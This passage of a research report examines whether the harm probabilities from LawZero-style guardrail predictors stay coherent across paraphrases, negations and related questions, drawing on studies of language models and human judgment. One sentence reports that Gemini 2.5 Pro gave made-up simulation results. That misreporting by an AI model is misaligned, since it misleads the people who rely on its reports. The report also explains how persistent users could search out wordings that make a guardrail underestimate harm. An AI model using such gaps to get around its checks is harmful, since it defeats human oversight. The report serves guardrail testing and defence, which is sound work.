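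Real queries would involve too many combinations of statements to check them all, so the system averages over randomly sampled combinations. This adds another error, which can be large for rare harms. In the worst case, an injury is certain if some hidden circumstance is true and impossible otherwise, and that circumstance has a 1% chance of being true. Each sample then contributes either 0 or 1 to the average. With 100 samples, the standard error is √(0.01 × 0.99 / 100), or about one percentage point, as large as the probability being estimated. About 37% of the time, none of the 100 samples includes the dangerous circumstance, and the harm estimate is zero. If the system draws separate samples for two paraphrases, there is a 46% chance that exactly one of them gets an estimate of zero.

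The noise is much smaller when no single circumstance determines whether the harm occurs. In the procedure example, each sample contributes either 3% or 0.5%, and the standard error with 100 samples is 0.1 percentage points. The same precision takes about 10,000 samples in the worst case. For a harm with a probability of 0.01%, keeping the standard error to a tenth of the estimate could take a million samples.

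Designers could use less computation by reusing the same random draws for every wording, or by weighting both possibilities for each important statement by their probabilities instead of sampling them. Ten yes-or-no statements have 1,024 combinations, which is manageable. But if the Explainer never proposes the dangerous circumstance, drawing more samples of the statements it does propose won't add it.

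*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) provides some evidence on whether the fast and slow routes agree in existing language models. Potash tested seven models on problems such as whether a textile plant will close, given reports from newspapers with different track records. In separate conversations, he asked each model for the probability of closure, the probability that one newspaper was careful, and the probability of closure if it was careful and if it was careless. He then compared the first answer with the average implied by the other three.

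The mean gap ranged from 0.08 in log-odds for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5. For the two most coherent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the gaps amounted to less than two percentage points. Potash asked some questions in three wordings, which let him separate random variation from disagreement that persisted across the wordings. He detected persistent disagreement in four of the seven models, although it was small in GPT-6.1 Sol. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same mean gap of 0.26, but GLM's came mostly from random variation, which repeated sampling would reduce, while much of Gemini's persisted across wordings. The persistent gaps varied from problem to problem, so developers couldn't remove them with one fixed correction.

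Averaging also didn't make the answers more accurate in general. The average was closer to the truth than the direct answer in only 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model. When the two differed greatly, the average was the better answer 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% of the time for Haiku. Direct answers that differed greatly from the average had two to five times the error of those that nearly matched it. A guardrail could therefore compute both and use neither when they are far apart.

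None of these models had LawZero's training, which penalizes inconsistent probabilities among explanations, so a finished predictor could do much better. Potash chose problems whose answers lay between 10% and 90%, so his results don't show how well the two routes would agree about a harm with a one-in-a-thousand chance.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, give stronger evidence that slow reasoning helps. They invented families of proteins, gave language models the probability of each experimental result for each family, and asked for updated probabilities as results came in. Without explicit reasoning, the models' answers soon drifted far from the exact posterior, but with reasoning, recent models came close to it. In a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified simulation as the method to use, but it had no way to run one and reported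 made-up results. Once it could run code, it approximated the posterior well.

In Potash's tests, by contrast, longer reasoning wasn't associated with better coherence. The two findings are compatible, since all seven of his models used some reasoning and he compared amounts of it. Reasoning seems to help most when it carries out a calculation that the problem fully specifies. The prompts in the protein experiments supplied every probability the models needed. A harm estimate would depend on numbers the predictor has to supply itself, and correct arithmetic on inconsistent numbers still gives inconsistent results.

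Filbry and colleagues also asked three models the same related questions in separate chats and in a single dialogue. They checked whether the answers stayed the same across paraphrases, obeyed the entailment rule, and gave a complete set of alternatives probabilities that added up to one. In separate chats, almost every combination of model and rule had violations in more than half of the scenarios. In a single dialogue, violations fell to 10% of scenarios for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4. These counts don't show how large the violations were, but they suggest that models can follow the rules much better when their earlier answers are in the context.

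LawZero's predictor would normally handle each query like a separate chat, because it keeps no memory between queries. Bengio and colleagues chose this partly for safety, since a system without memory has more difficulty carrying out a plan over many queries. But the predictor also can't look up its earlier answer about A when someone asks about A'. Its coherence has to come from training, unless the surrounding software puts the related questions and answers into the query.

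### Queries that users choose

The accuracy argument depends on an assumption by Bengio and colleagues that, as training continues, the predictor gets close to the posterior on all but a vanishing share of the queries people will send once the system is in use. From this they derive a property called epistemic caution, which rules out unjustified confidence. At the 1% level, a predictor lacks caution on a query if it gives a probability below 0.5% to something whose posterior probability is above 1%, or makes the matching error near certainty. If 1.5% is the right harm estimate in the example of A and A', then the predictor lacks caution when it gives 0.4% for A.

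They prove that the share of such failures falls to zero, but they assume the convergence and don't estimate how much training it would need. They acknowledge that, after any finite amount of training, the predictor may remain overconfident on some rare queries. That would be tolerable if rare queries came up by chance, since one failure per million queries, at 100 million queries a day, would mean about 100 failures a day, mostly on harmless subjects.

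This calculation changes when users try many versions of a request to find the rare failures. Once one version works, other people can copy it, so a wording that made up a billionth of all queries one week could be common the next. People who search for a predictor's mistakes will also send different queries to each new version of it. This violates the formal assumption that the distribution of queries depends on the training data and the world, and stays fixed as the predictor improves. The share of failures could fall to zero on any fixed set of queries while determined users kept finding new failures.

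The paper's safety theorem concerns harms that require many coordinated errors, so it doesn't close this gap. In one illustration, a chatbot gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, and the guardrail has to misjudge 100 critical turns in each user's conversations. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000. Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But someone seeking a single dangerous answer needs only one error. That person also supplies the coordination by discarding the wordings that fail, so the predictor's mistakes can lead to harm even if it has no hidden goal.

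The theorem's guarantees don't cover adversarial queries. Bengio and colleagues expect contextualization to give some protection against inserted commands, but they warn that an attack on the contextualization step could bypass that protection.

The recommended tests cover paraphrase, translation, entailment and contradiction. They also compare the predictor's answers about "X is true" and "someone said X", especially in fields where the training data contain mostly claims. A random set of paraphrases would measure the typical gap between answers to different wordings. Testers would also have to search for the wordings with the largest gaps to find out what a persistent user could achieve.

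## Human judgment as a case of approximate inference

People can't compute exact posteriors either, and psychologists have measured for decades how the wording of a question changes people's probability judgments. Some explain these changes as side effects of approximate Bayesian inference. Their models show step by step how a reasoner with coherent underlying beliefs could give different answers to equivalent questions.

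### Listing the ways an event could happen

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in *Support Theory* (1994) that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. A description's support, s, is the strength of the evidence a person can think of for it. The judged probability of a description H rather than an alternative A is s(H) / (s(H) + s(A)). Unpacking a description, which means listing the ways the event could happen, should raise its support by reminding people of possibilities they had overlooked or by making familiar ones more prominent.

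In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) tested the theory on 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. The doctors read about a 22-year-old woman with pain in her lower right abdomen. Half gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a longer list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. All the doctors knew the woman had only one condition and that their answers had to add up to 100%. On average, doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" a probability of 50%. The last four entries on the long list cover the same possibilities, but they received an average total of 69%. The longer list also cut the average probability of gastroenteritis from 31% to 16%.

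Suppose a predictor behaves this way and a guardrail has a 1% threshold. If "an injury of some kind" has 8 units of support and "no injury" has 992, the harm estimate is 0.8% and the system releases the answer. The designers then change the question to "a burn, a poisoning, a fracture or any other injury", which describes the same event. If the list raises the support from 8 to 12, the estimate becomes 12/1,004, or about 1.2%, and the system blocks the answer.

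Checking the negation rule wouldn't reveal this error, because the formula makes the two probabilities add up to 1 whatever the support is. Redelmeier and colleagues asked some medical students for the chance that a heart attack patient would survive his hospital stay, and others for the chance that he would die. The averages were 78% and 21%. But when they divided the same patient's future into four periods and asked each of 52 experts about one period, the four averages added up to 164%. Complementary judgments don't always add up to 1, though. Macchi, Osherson and Krantz, in *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, found conditions in which people's probabilities for a complete set of alternatives add up to less than 1.

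The wording affected decisions too. In another test by Redelmeier and colleagues, 148 medical students read about a woman with a fever and a headache. When the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% recommended a brain scan. When it also mentioned four more serious possibilities, 32% did, although the symptoms were the same.

Later experiments found that listing examples can also lower a probability judgment. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, asked students questions such as how likely a cheerful eight-year-old was to hate some types of pets. Answers to the plain questions averaged 56.2%. Adding a typical example, as in "tarantulas or some other types of pets", made little difference (57.3%), but adding an atypical one, such as horses, lowered the average to 44.6%. Sloman,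 Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, found the same pattern. The original support theory can't explain this, because it implies that an extra example never reduces support.

### Sampling from a starting point

Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman (2017), in *Where do hypotheses come from?*, explain both effects with a single process. They suppose that people consider explanations one at a time:

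1. The reasoner starts with one explanation and thinks of another at random.
2. If the new explanation is more probable, the reasoner moves to it. If it is less probable, the chance of moving equals the ratio of the two probabilities, so an explanation a quarter as probable has a one-in-four chance.
3. If the reasoner doesn't move, the current explanation counts again.
4. After many steps, the judged probability of a category is the share of steps spent on explanations within it.

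This method, called Markov chain Monte Carlo, needs only relative probabilities, and its answer approaches the exact posterior as the number of steps grows. After a few steps, the answer still depends on the starting point, which the question's wording can determine.

Suppose a patient has a fever, nausea and fatigue, and the question is whether a gastrointestinal disease is responsible. If the question mentions food poisoning and stomach flu, the reasoner starts with two good explanations in the category and is sure to count both. Without these typical examples, the reasoner might miss one, so mentioning them raises the estimate. If the question mentions stomach cancer instead, the reasoner starts with a poor explanation and soon moves on, often to a respiratory disease, because most alternatives are more probable. More of the steps then fall outside the category, which lowers the estimate.

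The same process can lower an estimate when evidence of danger is added. In one simulation, Dasgupta and colleagues added a grandmother's stomach cancer to the patient's history and raised the prior probability of that disease from 5% to 6%. This should slightly increase the probability of a gastrointestinal cause. But it also made the sampler start at stomach cancer, and the estimate fell when there were few samples. A guardrail with this flaw might become less strict when a minor warning sign is added to its input.

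To test the model on people, Dasgupta and colleagues named one object in a scene, such as a table, and asked for the probability that the scene also contained an object starting with a given letter. Some questions listed typical examples ("chair, computer, curtain"), some listed atypical ones ("cannon, cow, canoe"), and some listed none. Among 59 participants, typical lists raised the estimates and atypical lists lowered them. A second experiment, with 180 participants, used lists that were typical for one named object and atypical for another. Atypical lists again lowered the estimates, but typical lists had no clear effect.

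If sampling causes these effects, they should grow when people have less time to think. Cutting the time limit from 20 seconds to 5 gave mixed results. Within that experiment, faster answers showed a stronger effect of typical lists, but not of atypical ones. Making people memorize digits strengthened only the effect of atypical lists. The number of samples that best fitted the answers fell from 230 in the first experiment to 170 under time pressure and 110 with the memory task. But the assumed number of hidden objects also changed between fits, so these figures are only weak evidence about how many samples people take.

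### A prior for small samples

A sampler also has to turn a count into a probability. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, point out that small samples make raw frequencies too extreme. Someone who imagines one throw at a fairground coconut, and imagines it succeeding, shouldn't conclude that every throw will succeed. In their model, people who imagine N cases and find the event in S of them give the answer (S + β) / (N + 2β). This is the same as adding β imaginary cases in which the event happens and β in which it doesn't. If the underlying probability is p, the average answer is

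N/(N + 2β) × p + β/(N + 2β).

This pulls every estimate toward 50%, and the pull is strongest when N is small. With β = 1 and ten cases, the average estimate of a 0.4% risk is 8.7%. An event that appears in none of the cases still gets an estimate of 1/(N + 2), so a guardrail with a 1% threshold would block every answer if its predictor used fewer than 98 cases.

The correction usually makes estimates more accurate, but it also makes them incoherent. With β = 1, one throw that hits the coconut and knocks it off gives a probability of 2/3 for hitting it, 2/3 for hitting it and knocking it off, and 1/3 for hitting it without knocking it off. The last two should add up to the first, 2/3, but they add up to 1.

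The model can also produce estimates that break the entailment rule. Zhu and colleagues suppose that people take fewer samples for a compound event because each one takes more work to check. Suppose an injury has a 5% probability and the reasoner takes 20 samples, while "the user follows the instructions and is injured" has a 4% probability and the reasoner takes only eight. With β = 1, the average estimates are 9.1% for the injury and 13.2% for the compound event, even though the compound event can't be more probable than the injury. Two paraphrases would get the same average estimate if the reasoner took the same number of samples for both, so the model explains errors across related events better than errors across synonyms.

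Zhu and colleagues describe a different prior that would remove the average incoherence by assigning imaginary cases to complete outcomes. In the coconut example there are four outcomes, because the throw can hit or miss and the coconut can fall or stay. Assigning one imaginary case to each gives a probability of 3/5 for a hit, 2/5 for a hit that knocks the coconut off and 1/5 for a hit that doesn't. The last two add up to the first, as they should. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people don't use this prior because real questions rarely make clear which events are simple and which are compound. Software could use it wherever designers specify the outcomes in advance.

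### Learning to infer

*A theory of learning to infer* (Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues, 2020) proposes a third source of error. In this theory, people learn a direct mapping from questions to probabilities, and the mapping improves with practice on the questions they usually meet. A mapping with limited capacity does best on common questions and can go wrong on unusual ones. The theory thus describes human judgment as amortized inference, the method LawZero plans to use.

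Suppose a doctor works in a clinic where 10% of patients have a certain disease. A test for it is positive for 90% of patients with the disease and 10% of those without it. A positive result therefore means a 50% chance of disease, and the doctor learns to give that answer. She then moves to a clinic where only one patient in a thousand has the disease. The correct answer there is about 0.9%, but she still answers 50%, because her experience never required her to account for the base rate.

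The theory helps explain why some studies find that people neglect prior probabilities while others find that they neglect new evidence. In an experiment, Dasgupta and colleagues produced either bias by changing the mix of questions people received. The theory also suggests that rewording a familiar question could, but need not, change people's answers if the new wording made the question resemble a different group of training questions, or none.

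### Other explanations of the human data

Random misremembering could produce the same pull toward the middle as a Bayesian prior. In Costello and Watts's model, people count remembered cases but misread each one with probability d. The average estimate is then (1 − 2d)p + d, which equals the Bayesian sampler's average when d = β/(N + 2β). The two models make different predictions about conditional probabilities, so Zhu and colleagues asked students about English weather, including how likely frost was on an icy day. The Bayesian sampler best fit the average answers of 40 of 59 students in one experiment and 52 of 84 in another. When Zhu and colleagues fitted individual answers and allowed large samples, Costello and Watts's model did equally well in the first experiment and better in the second.

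People may also interpret a list as changing the question. On this account, "a disease" brings typical diseases to mind, and a list of atypical diseases replaces them instead of adding to them. In the 2001 study, Hadjichristidis and colleagues had some students memorize words that included the same examples before answering the plain questions. Their answers averaged about 55%, close to the 56.2% average among students who had memorized nothing. The examples changed the answers only when they appeared in the question itself, which favours the interpretation account over one in which any reminder of the examples would change the answers.

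Probability judgments also depend on how varied the listed examples are. Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Pillai, in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, ran four experiments with 1,115 participants. People thought an Italian businessman was more likely to visit "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki, or some other European city" than "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague, or some other European city". A varied list may bring more of the category to mind, while a list of eastern cities may keep attention on eastern Europe. If a predictor interpreted "injury" too narrowly, it would have the meaning wrong, and drawing more samples from the wrong set of injuries wouldn't correct that.

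### Similar patterns in language models

*Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) looked for the sampler's pattern in GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two sizes of Llama 2. The researchers asked the models for the probabilities of 24 pairs of weather and political events and combinations of each pair. They checked whether the answers satisfied equations such as P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0. A pull toward 50% adds a constant to each estimate, so the errors mostly cancel in equations with equal numbers of plus and minus terms and build up in the others. The models' errors followed this pattern, as people's do. Repeated answers to the same question also varied most when their average was near 50%. Within each family, the larger model was more coherent and less variable, but no model was fully coherent.

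Zhu and Griffiths suggest that next-word prediction may involve implicit Bayesian inference, with a prior like the sampler's, but their results don't establish this. They acknowledge that the noise model could account for the same patterns, and that someone who answered 50% to every question would produce similar errors in the equations. A language model could also pick up human habits from text in which people state probabilities. The paper is best read as early evidence that language models' errors resemble people's.

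A uniform pull toward 50% probably doesn't explain all the errors in newer models. Developers could reverse such a pull by calculating (estimate − d)/(1 − 2d), but the problem-specific gaps that Potash found would remain.

### How far the analogy applies to a trained predictor

Models of human judgment show that approximate inference can make answers depend on wording even when the underlying probabilities are coherent, but this doesn't imply that a large trained predictor must have the same problem. The effect of the starting point fades as samples accumulate, and a program can keep related answers consistent by estimating them all from the same samples, which people seem unable to do.

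Hypothesis sampling is most relevant to LawZero's slower mode, where the Explainer might propose different statements for different wordings. It is less relevant to a single fast pass through a network, which needn't search through explanations. Learned inference is a closer comparison for the fast pass, and its main implication is that estimates may be less reliable on questions that training rarely covered. Most of the human experiments also involved events that people considered fairly likely, so designers can't use the size of these effects to predict how much a one-in-a-thousand harm estimate would change. They can still use the experimental method by asking a predictor about "any injury", then repeating the question with common injuries listed and again with obscure ones.

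## Tests of logical coherence in language model forecasts

Researchers test language models for coherence by asking about logically related events and checking whether the probabilities are consistent with each other. Designers could test harm estimates the same way. A tester first has to decide which number to treat as the model's probability, because there are several ways to obtain a probability from a model.

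### Which number to test

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe three methods of estimating a model's confidence. A researcher can ask the model to state its confidence. She can ask the same question many times and count the answers, so that 95 replies of "David Fincher" out of 100 to "Who directed Fight Club?" indicate a confidence of about 95%. Or she can ask whether a statement is true or false and look up the probability the model gives to "True" as the next word. Keeling and Street find it plausible that language models have credences, or degrees of belief, but consider the evidence inconclusive. They also warn that these methods could fail to measure a model's credences even if it has them.

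*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition of a model's credence in a claim p based on next-word probabilities. Given the question "Is it the case that p?", the credence is the total probability of replies that amount to yes, divided by the total probability of replies that amount to either yes or no. If a model has a 30% chance of replying yes, 20% of replying no and 50% of evading the question, its credence is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2), or 60%. The definition uses only the model's answers, so it fails for a model that answers contrary to what it believes.

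It isn't obvious that such numbers ought to be coherent. A model trained only to predict text learns from text that contradicts itself, and Hofweber and colleagues argue that coherence becomes a fair standard only once developers train the model to be truthful. They rely on the philosopher James Joyce's theorem that, for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set has a lower total squared error however events turn out. In the earlier example, replacing the estimates for A (0.4%) and A' (1.5%) with 0.95% lowers the total squared error by about 0.00006 whether or not the injury happens. Incoherence therefore always reduces accuracy, but here the reduction is tiny, as it was under the logarithmic score.

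The result of a coherence test can depend on how researchers obtain the model's probabilities. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked Qwen3.8-27B, a model with downloadable weights, whether a label applied to a text and, separately, whether it did not apply. The two probabilities should add up to 1, but their sum averaged 0.74 with next-word probabilities and 1.05 when the model stated its probabilities in writing. With next-word probabilities, the model leaned towards "no" for both the statement and its denial in 196 of 480 pairs. With stated probabilities, it leaned towards "yes" for both in 47 pairs.

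A guardrail compares one particular number with its threshold, so its designers need that number to be coherent, whether or not the model has beliefs. The Qwen results show that a test of one kind of number may not apply to another, so designers would have to test the kind their guardrail uses.

### Betting against fifteen models

Andrews and Sarkar tested the probabilities a language model stated for stock returns. They drew 100 stock-days, each a single company's stock on one date between August and December 2025. For each stock-day, the model received the previous 60 daily returns, scaled to a standard deviation of 1, and forecast the next day's return. The researchers divided the possible returns into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1. These ranges and their combinations make 14 events, excluding the impossible and certain events. They asked each question in a separate session,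 so the model, like LawZero's predictor, couldn't see its other answers.

The researchers measured incoherence by the arbitrage profit, which is the largest profit an opponent can guarantee per dollar staked when the stated probabilities serve as ticket prices. In symbols, it is

max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ].

Here pᵢ is the stated probability of event i, and bᵢ is the stake on it, which is negative if the opponent sells. Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 otherwise. The absolute values of the stakes sum to at most 1. By de Finetti's theorem, the profit is zero exactly when the probabilities are coherent.

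In one particularly incoherent set of answers, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but they add up to 0.7833. The opponent buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range, for 26.11 cents in total, and sells a third of a ticket on the wide range for 27.22 cents. If the return falls in either narrow range, the ticket bought pays what the opponent owes on the ticket sold, and if it falls elsewhere, no ticket pays. The opponent keeps the 1.11-cent difference in every case.

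The arbitrage profit also equals the smallest correction that would make the probabilities coherent, measured by the largest change to any one of them. In this example, that correction raises the probability of each narrow range by 1.11 percentage points and lowers that of the wide range by the same amount. The exact posterior is coherent, so at least one of the model's estimates must differ from it by at least 1.11 points.

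Most of the experiments used GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights that had looked unusually coherent in early trials. Its mean arbitrage profit was 0.21 cents per dollar. The profit was at least 0.1 cents on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 1 cent on six. Rounding could account for at most 0.005 cents.

The other 14 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were all less coherent. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, with a mean profit of 0.1994. This means that its least accurate estimate for each stock-day was wrong by at least 19.9 percentage points on average.

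Accuracy varied much less than incoherence. Andrews and Sarkar measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). The scores ran from 0.1966 to 0.2157, and a forecaster who always answered 50% would get 0.25. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The range of Brier scores was probably narrow partly because nobody can forecast the next day's stock returns very well. A developer who looked only at accuracy would still have seen little difference between models whose incoherence varied almost a hundredfold.

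### Linked events, stray remarks and shared questions

Harm queries would often have many logical connections, since an injury can be serious or slight and can happen to the user or to somebody else. Andrews and Sarkar found that such connections raised incoherence. They compared sets of equal size, because adding events to a set can never lower its arbitrage profit, as the opponent can ignore the new ones. Each set had the probabilities of one stock's four ranges and of four joint events, such as "stock A falls in the lowest range and stock B in the highest".

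The four joint events in each linked set covered every possibility for stock B within a single range of stock A, so their probabilities had to add up to that range's probability. The other sets spread the joint events over different ranges of stock A, so this constraint did not apply. Mean profit was 0.00097 higher on the linked sets. In a similar comparison across two days instead of two stocks, the increase was 0.0021, as much as the model's entire profit in the basic test.

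Irrelevant remarks increased incoherence more. The researchers added a note from the person requesting the forecast, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" or a mention that the person's phone battery was at 70%. Most of the seven notes increased incoherence significantly. The largest increases, about tenfold, came from a remark that the person felt optimistic and one that began "I don't know much about forecasting" and gave a gut feeling of around 70%. Optimism might be weak evidence about a stock, but even real evidence should not make the 14 probabilities incoherent.

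A small pull towards the number in a remark could explain an increase of this size. If the gut feeling moved every estimate 5% of the way towards 70%, the probabilities of the four ranges would add up to 1.09 instead of 1, and an opponent who sold a quarter of a ticket on each would make 2.25 cents per dollar. The same pull would raise a harm estimate of 0.4% to about 3.9%, so a guardrail with a 1% threshold would block a safe answer. LawZero expects its predictor to treat a user's opinion as a record of what the user said, which GPT-OSS-120B evidently didn't do reliably.

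Relevant information in the prompt had mixed effects. Incoherence fell when the prompt listed how many of the 60 past returns lay in each range, but rose sharply when the prompt told the model to count them itself and use the proportions as starting estimates. Naming the company raised incoherence slightly, and adding a news headline raised it a lot. A harm query would usually include a conversation, so testing a predictor on questions without that context could make it look more coherent than it would be in use.

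Asking about all 14 events in one query almost eliminated the incoherence, leaving about as much as rounding would produce. Asking about an event and its complement together also reduced incoherence, but pairing events with weaker logical relations increased it. As in Filbry and colleagues' single dialogues, the model's probabilities were more coherent when the related questions were in its context.

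Designers could use this by asking about every kind of injury in a single query. The answers would then probably satisfy the entailment and negation rules among themselves. But if a user rewords the request, the model is queried again, and the new answers could be coherent among themselves and still disagree with the first set. For example, the first set might give a serious injury 0.4% and any injury 0.8%, while the second gives 1.5% and 3%. Both estimates are below a 1% threshold in the first set and above it in the second.

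Averaging repeated answers helped only a little. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five repeats 95% of the time, so there was little random variation to remove. Repeating a harm query would therefore be a poor test of reliability, since a model can give the same wrong estimate every time.

### Checks on other kinds of questions

The method goes back to Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. They wanted to find mistakes in systems that may know more than the people testing them, and began with chess. Rotating or mirroring a chess position without pawns or castling doesn't change who should win, so it works like a paraphrase. Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human, usually gave such equivalent positions similar evaluations. But on its scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win), the evaluations differed by more than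 0.75 in about 0.01% of randomly chosen positions. In three runs of an algorithm that searched for inconsistent positions, the share rose to between 0.08% and 0.2%.

These results suggest that a very capable predictor might answer consistently on almost every query people normally send, yet someone looking for contradictions could still find them several times more often than they would by chance. Increasing Leela's search eightfold reduced the number of failures by a factor of between 3 and 6.6 but didn't eliminate them.

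Fluri and colleagues found a similar contrast in a small language model trained to predict whether a legal case involved a human rights violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed the model's decision, but rewording the fact it weighted most heavily reversed half of its "no violation" predictions. The model is now very old, but the experiment shows that tests with random rewordings can miss most of a model's inconsistency.

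The researchers asked GPT-4 to forecast events such as whether Cavendish bananas would fall below half of world banana exports by 2035. They counted an inconsistency as strong if it exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4 had strong inconsistencies on 10.9% of negation tests, 12.5% of paraphrase tests and 58.8% of tests of Bayes' rule. Repeating identical questions showed that random variation accounted for less than a fifth of the strong paraphrase failures. When the researchers told the model to consider the opposite question before answering, strong negation failures fell to 2.9% but strong paraphrase failures rose to 17.3%, so a model that does well on one test may still do poorly on another.

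*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to ten rules, including paraphrase invariance, negation, entailment, and rules for "and", "or" and conditional probabilities. The researchers took questions from forecasting websites and news articles, generated related questions, and put each one to the tested model separately. The model failed a test if its answers were at least about as incoherent as giving 50% to a statement and 60% to its denial. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed more than half of the paraphrase tests. It failed 27% of the entailment tests based on the websites' questions and 18% of those based on news articles. A language model wrote and screened the related questions, so some failures may come from pairs that were not quite equivalent.

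More coherent forecasters were generally more accurate here too, but the strength of the relationship varied by rule. For a rule linking conditional and joint probabilities, the correlation between incoherence and Brier score was 0.92 on the websites' questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For paraphrase invariance, the correlations were 0.57 and 0.13, respectively. Forecasting accuracy may therefore be a poor guide to whether a model gives two wordings the same probability.

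Newer models obey some rules almost perfectly. In the English tests of *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never broke the conjunction rule by giving two events together a higher probability than one of them alone. But their answers moved in the wrong direction in about 30% of the benchmark's dose-response tests, where a probability should move in one direction as a quantity increases. The models could be better at the conjunction rule because breaking it is a textbook example of human irrationality that appears many times in their training data. Dose-response tests may be more relevant to a guardrail than conjunction tests, because a harm estimate should rise with the amount of a toxin.

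Potash also found that the models followed simple probability rules well. When he asked separately about each possible state of a hidden cause, every model's probabilities typically added up to within 0.02 of 1. The gaps between direct answers and averages over explanations varied more. DeepSeek V4-Pro had a median gap of only 0.013 in log-odds, but its gap was consistently larger on a few problems. A low median could hide failures that a persistent user would look for and reuse.

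### Models that return only probabilities

In September 2026 the company TypeSafe introduced Jev, a model that takes a text and a question and returns a probability instead of writing a reply. This makes it closer in form to LawZero's predictor than a chatbot is. TypeSafe hasn't published Jev's architecture and describes its training only as reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions.

Li and colleagues gave Jev 160 texts, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applied. The sum of Jev's probabilities for a label and for the label's denial differed from 1 by an average of 0.064, about half the average difference for Qwen's stated probabilities. But when the researchers asked about the three labels separately, Jev's probabilities added up to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 for 159 of the 160 texts. Jev also broke the entailment rule by more than five percentage points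 in 8.4% of tests.

The wording of a negation affected Jev's probabilities about as much as the logic did. With labels X, Y and Z, "not X" and "either Y or Z" describe the same event, but Jev's probabilities for them differed by 0.060 on average. Jev usually gave the explicit list the lower probability, the opposite of what support theory predicts for people. Unlike GPT-OSS-120B, Jev didn't become more coherent when it received all the questions about a text in one request. Putting related harm queries together would therefore improve coherence only if the model uses each query when answering the others.

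Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, tested Jev and a similar model, Laya, on 2,500 short questions and requests to digital assistants. The specific labels for these texts were grouped into broad categories. For each text, Joy asked the models for the probabilities of the categories, of all the specific labels, and of the specific labels within each category, assuming that the category was correct. A category's probability should equal the sum of the probabilities of its specific labels.

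For the question "How far is the service line from the net in tennis?", Jev gave a probability of 0.83 that the answer was a distance but only 0.71 that it was numeric, although the labels treat a distance as a kind of numeric answer. Laya gave "numeric" a probability of 0.97, while its probabilities for all the specific numeric labels added up to 0.003. Joy measured the total disagreement on a scale from 0 to 1. The averages for the three sets of texts ranged from 0.22 to 0.35 for Jev and from 0.42 to 0.69 for Laya.

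Some of this disagreement is about what the labels mean. When a user asked for help paying an electricity bill, Jev gave full probability to the specific label "pay bill" but none to "banking", the category that contains it. It gave "utility" a higher probability, which is a reasonable reading for anyone who hasn't seen which labels belong to which category. The same problem could arise in a guardrail that uses "physical harm" in one query and "poisoning" in another without defining either.

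Joy also calculated each specific label's probability by multiplying its category's probability by the label's probability within that category. On one set of texts, this lowered Jev's accuracy from 91.0% to 68.1% but raised Laya's from 23.1% to 44.4%. As with Potash's averages, neither method was better for every model. A cautious guardrail could use the highest of the conflicting harm estimates, though this would block more safe answers.

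### Rare harms and the scale of measurement

Most of these tests involve fairly likely events, such as a return within one standard deviation of zero. A guardrail's estimates need to be coherent for much less likely events, where common measures of incoherence can make large disagreements look minor.

Paleka and colleagues partly correct for this. They imagine a market in which a trader's profit depends on the logarithm of the probabilities, so errors near 0 and 1 count for more. For two estimates p and q of the same event, the guaranteed profit in this market is −2 ln(√(pq) + √((1−p)(1−q))). They use this profit as a score and count 0.01 or more as a failure. The table gives this score and the arbitrage profit for three pairs of estimates.

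| Two estimates for one event | Arbitrage profit | Logarithmic score | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 50% | 0.050 | 0.010 | 1.5 |
| 0.4% and 1.5% | 0.0055 | 0.0035 | 3.8 |
| 0.05% and 0.45% | 0.0020 | 0.0020 | 9.0 |

Both measures fall as the ratio of the odds rises. The estimates of 0.4% and 1.5% would easily pass the logarithmic test, even though they lead to opposite decisions at a 1% threshold. The last pair has about the same arbitrage profit as GPT-OSS-120B had in its basic test, although one estimate is nine times the other. Anyone testing a guardrail should therefore compare odds and count how often the estimates for equivalent queries fall on opposite sides of the actual threshold.

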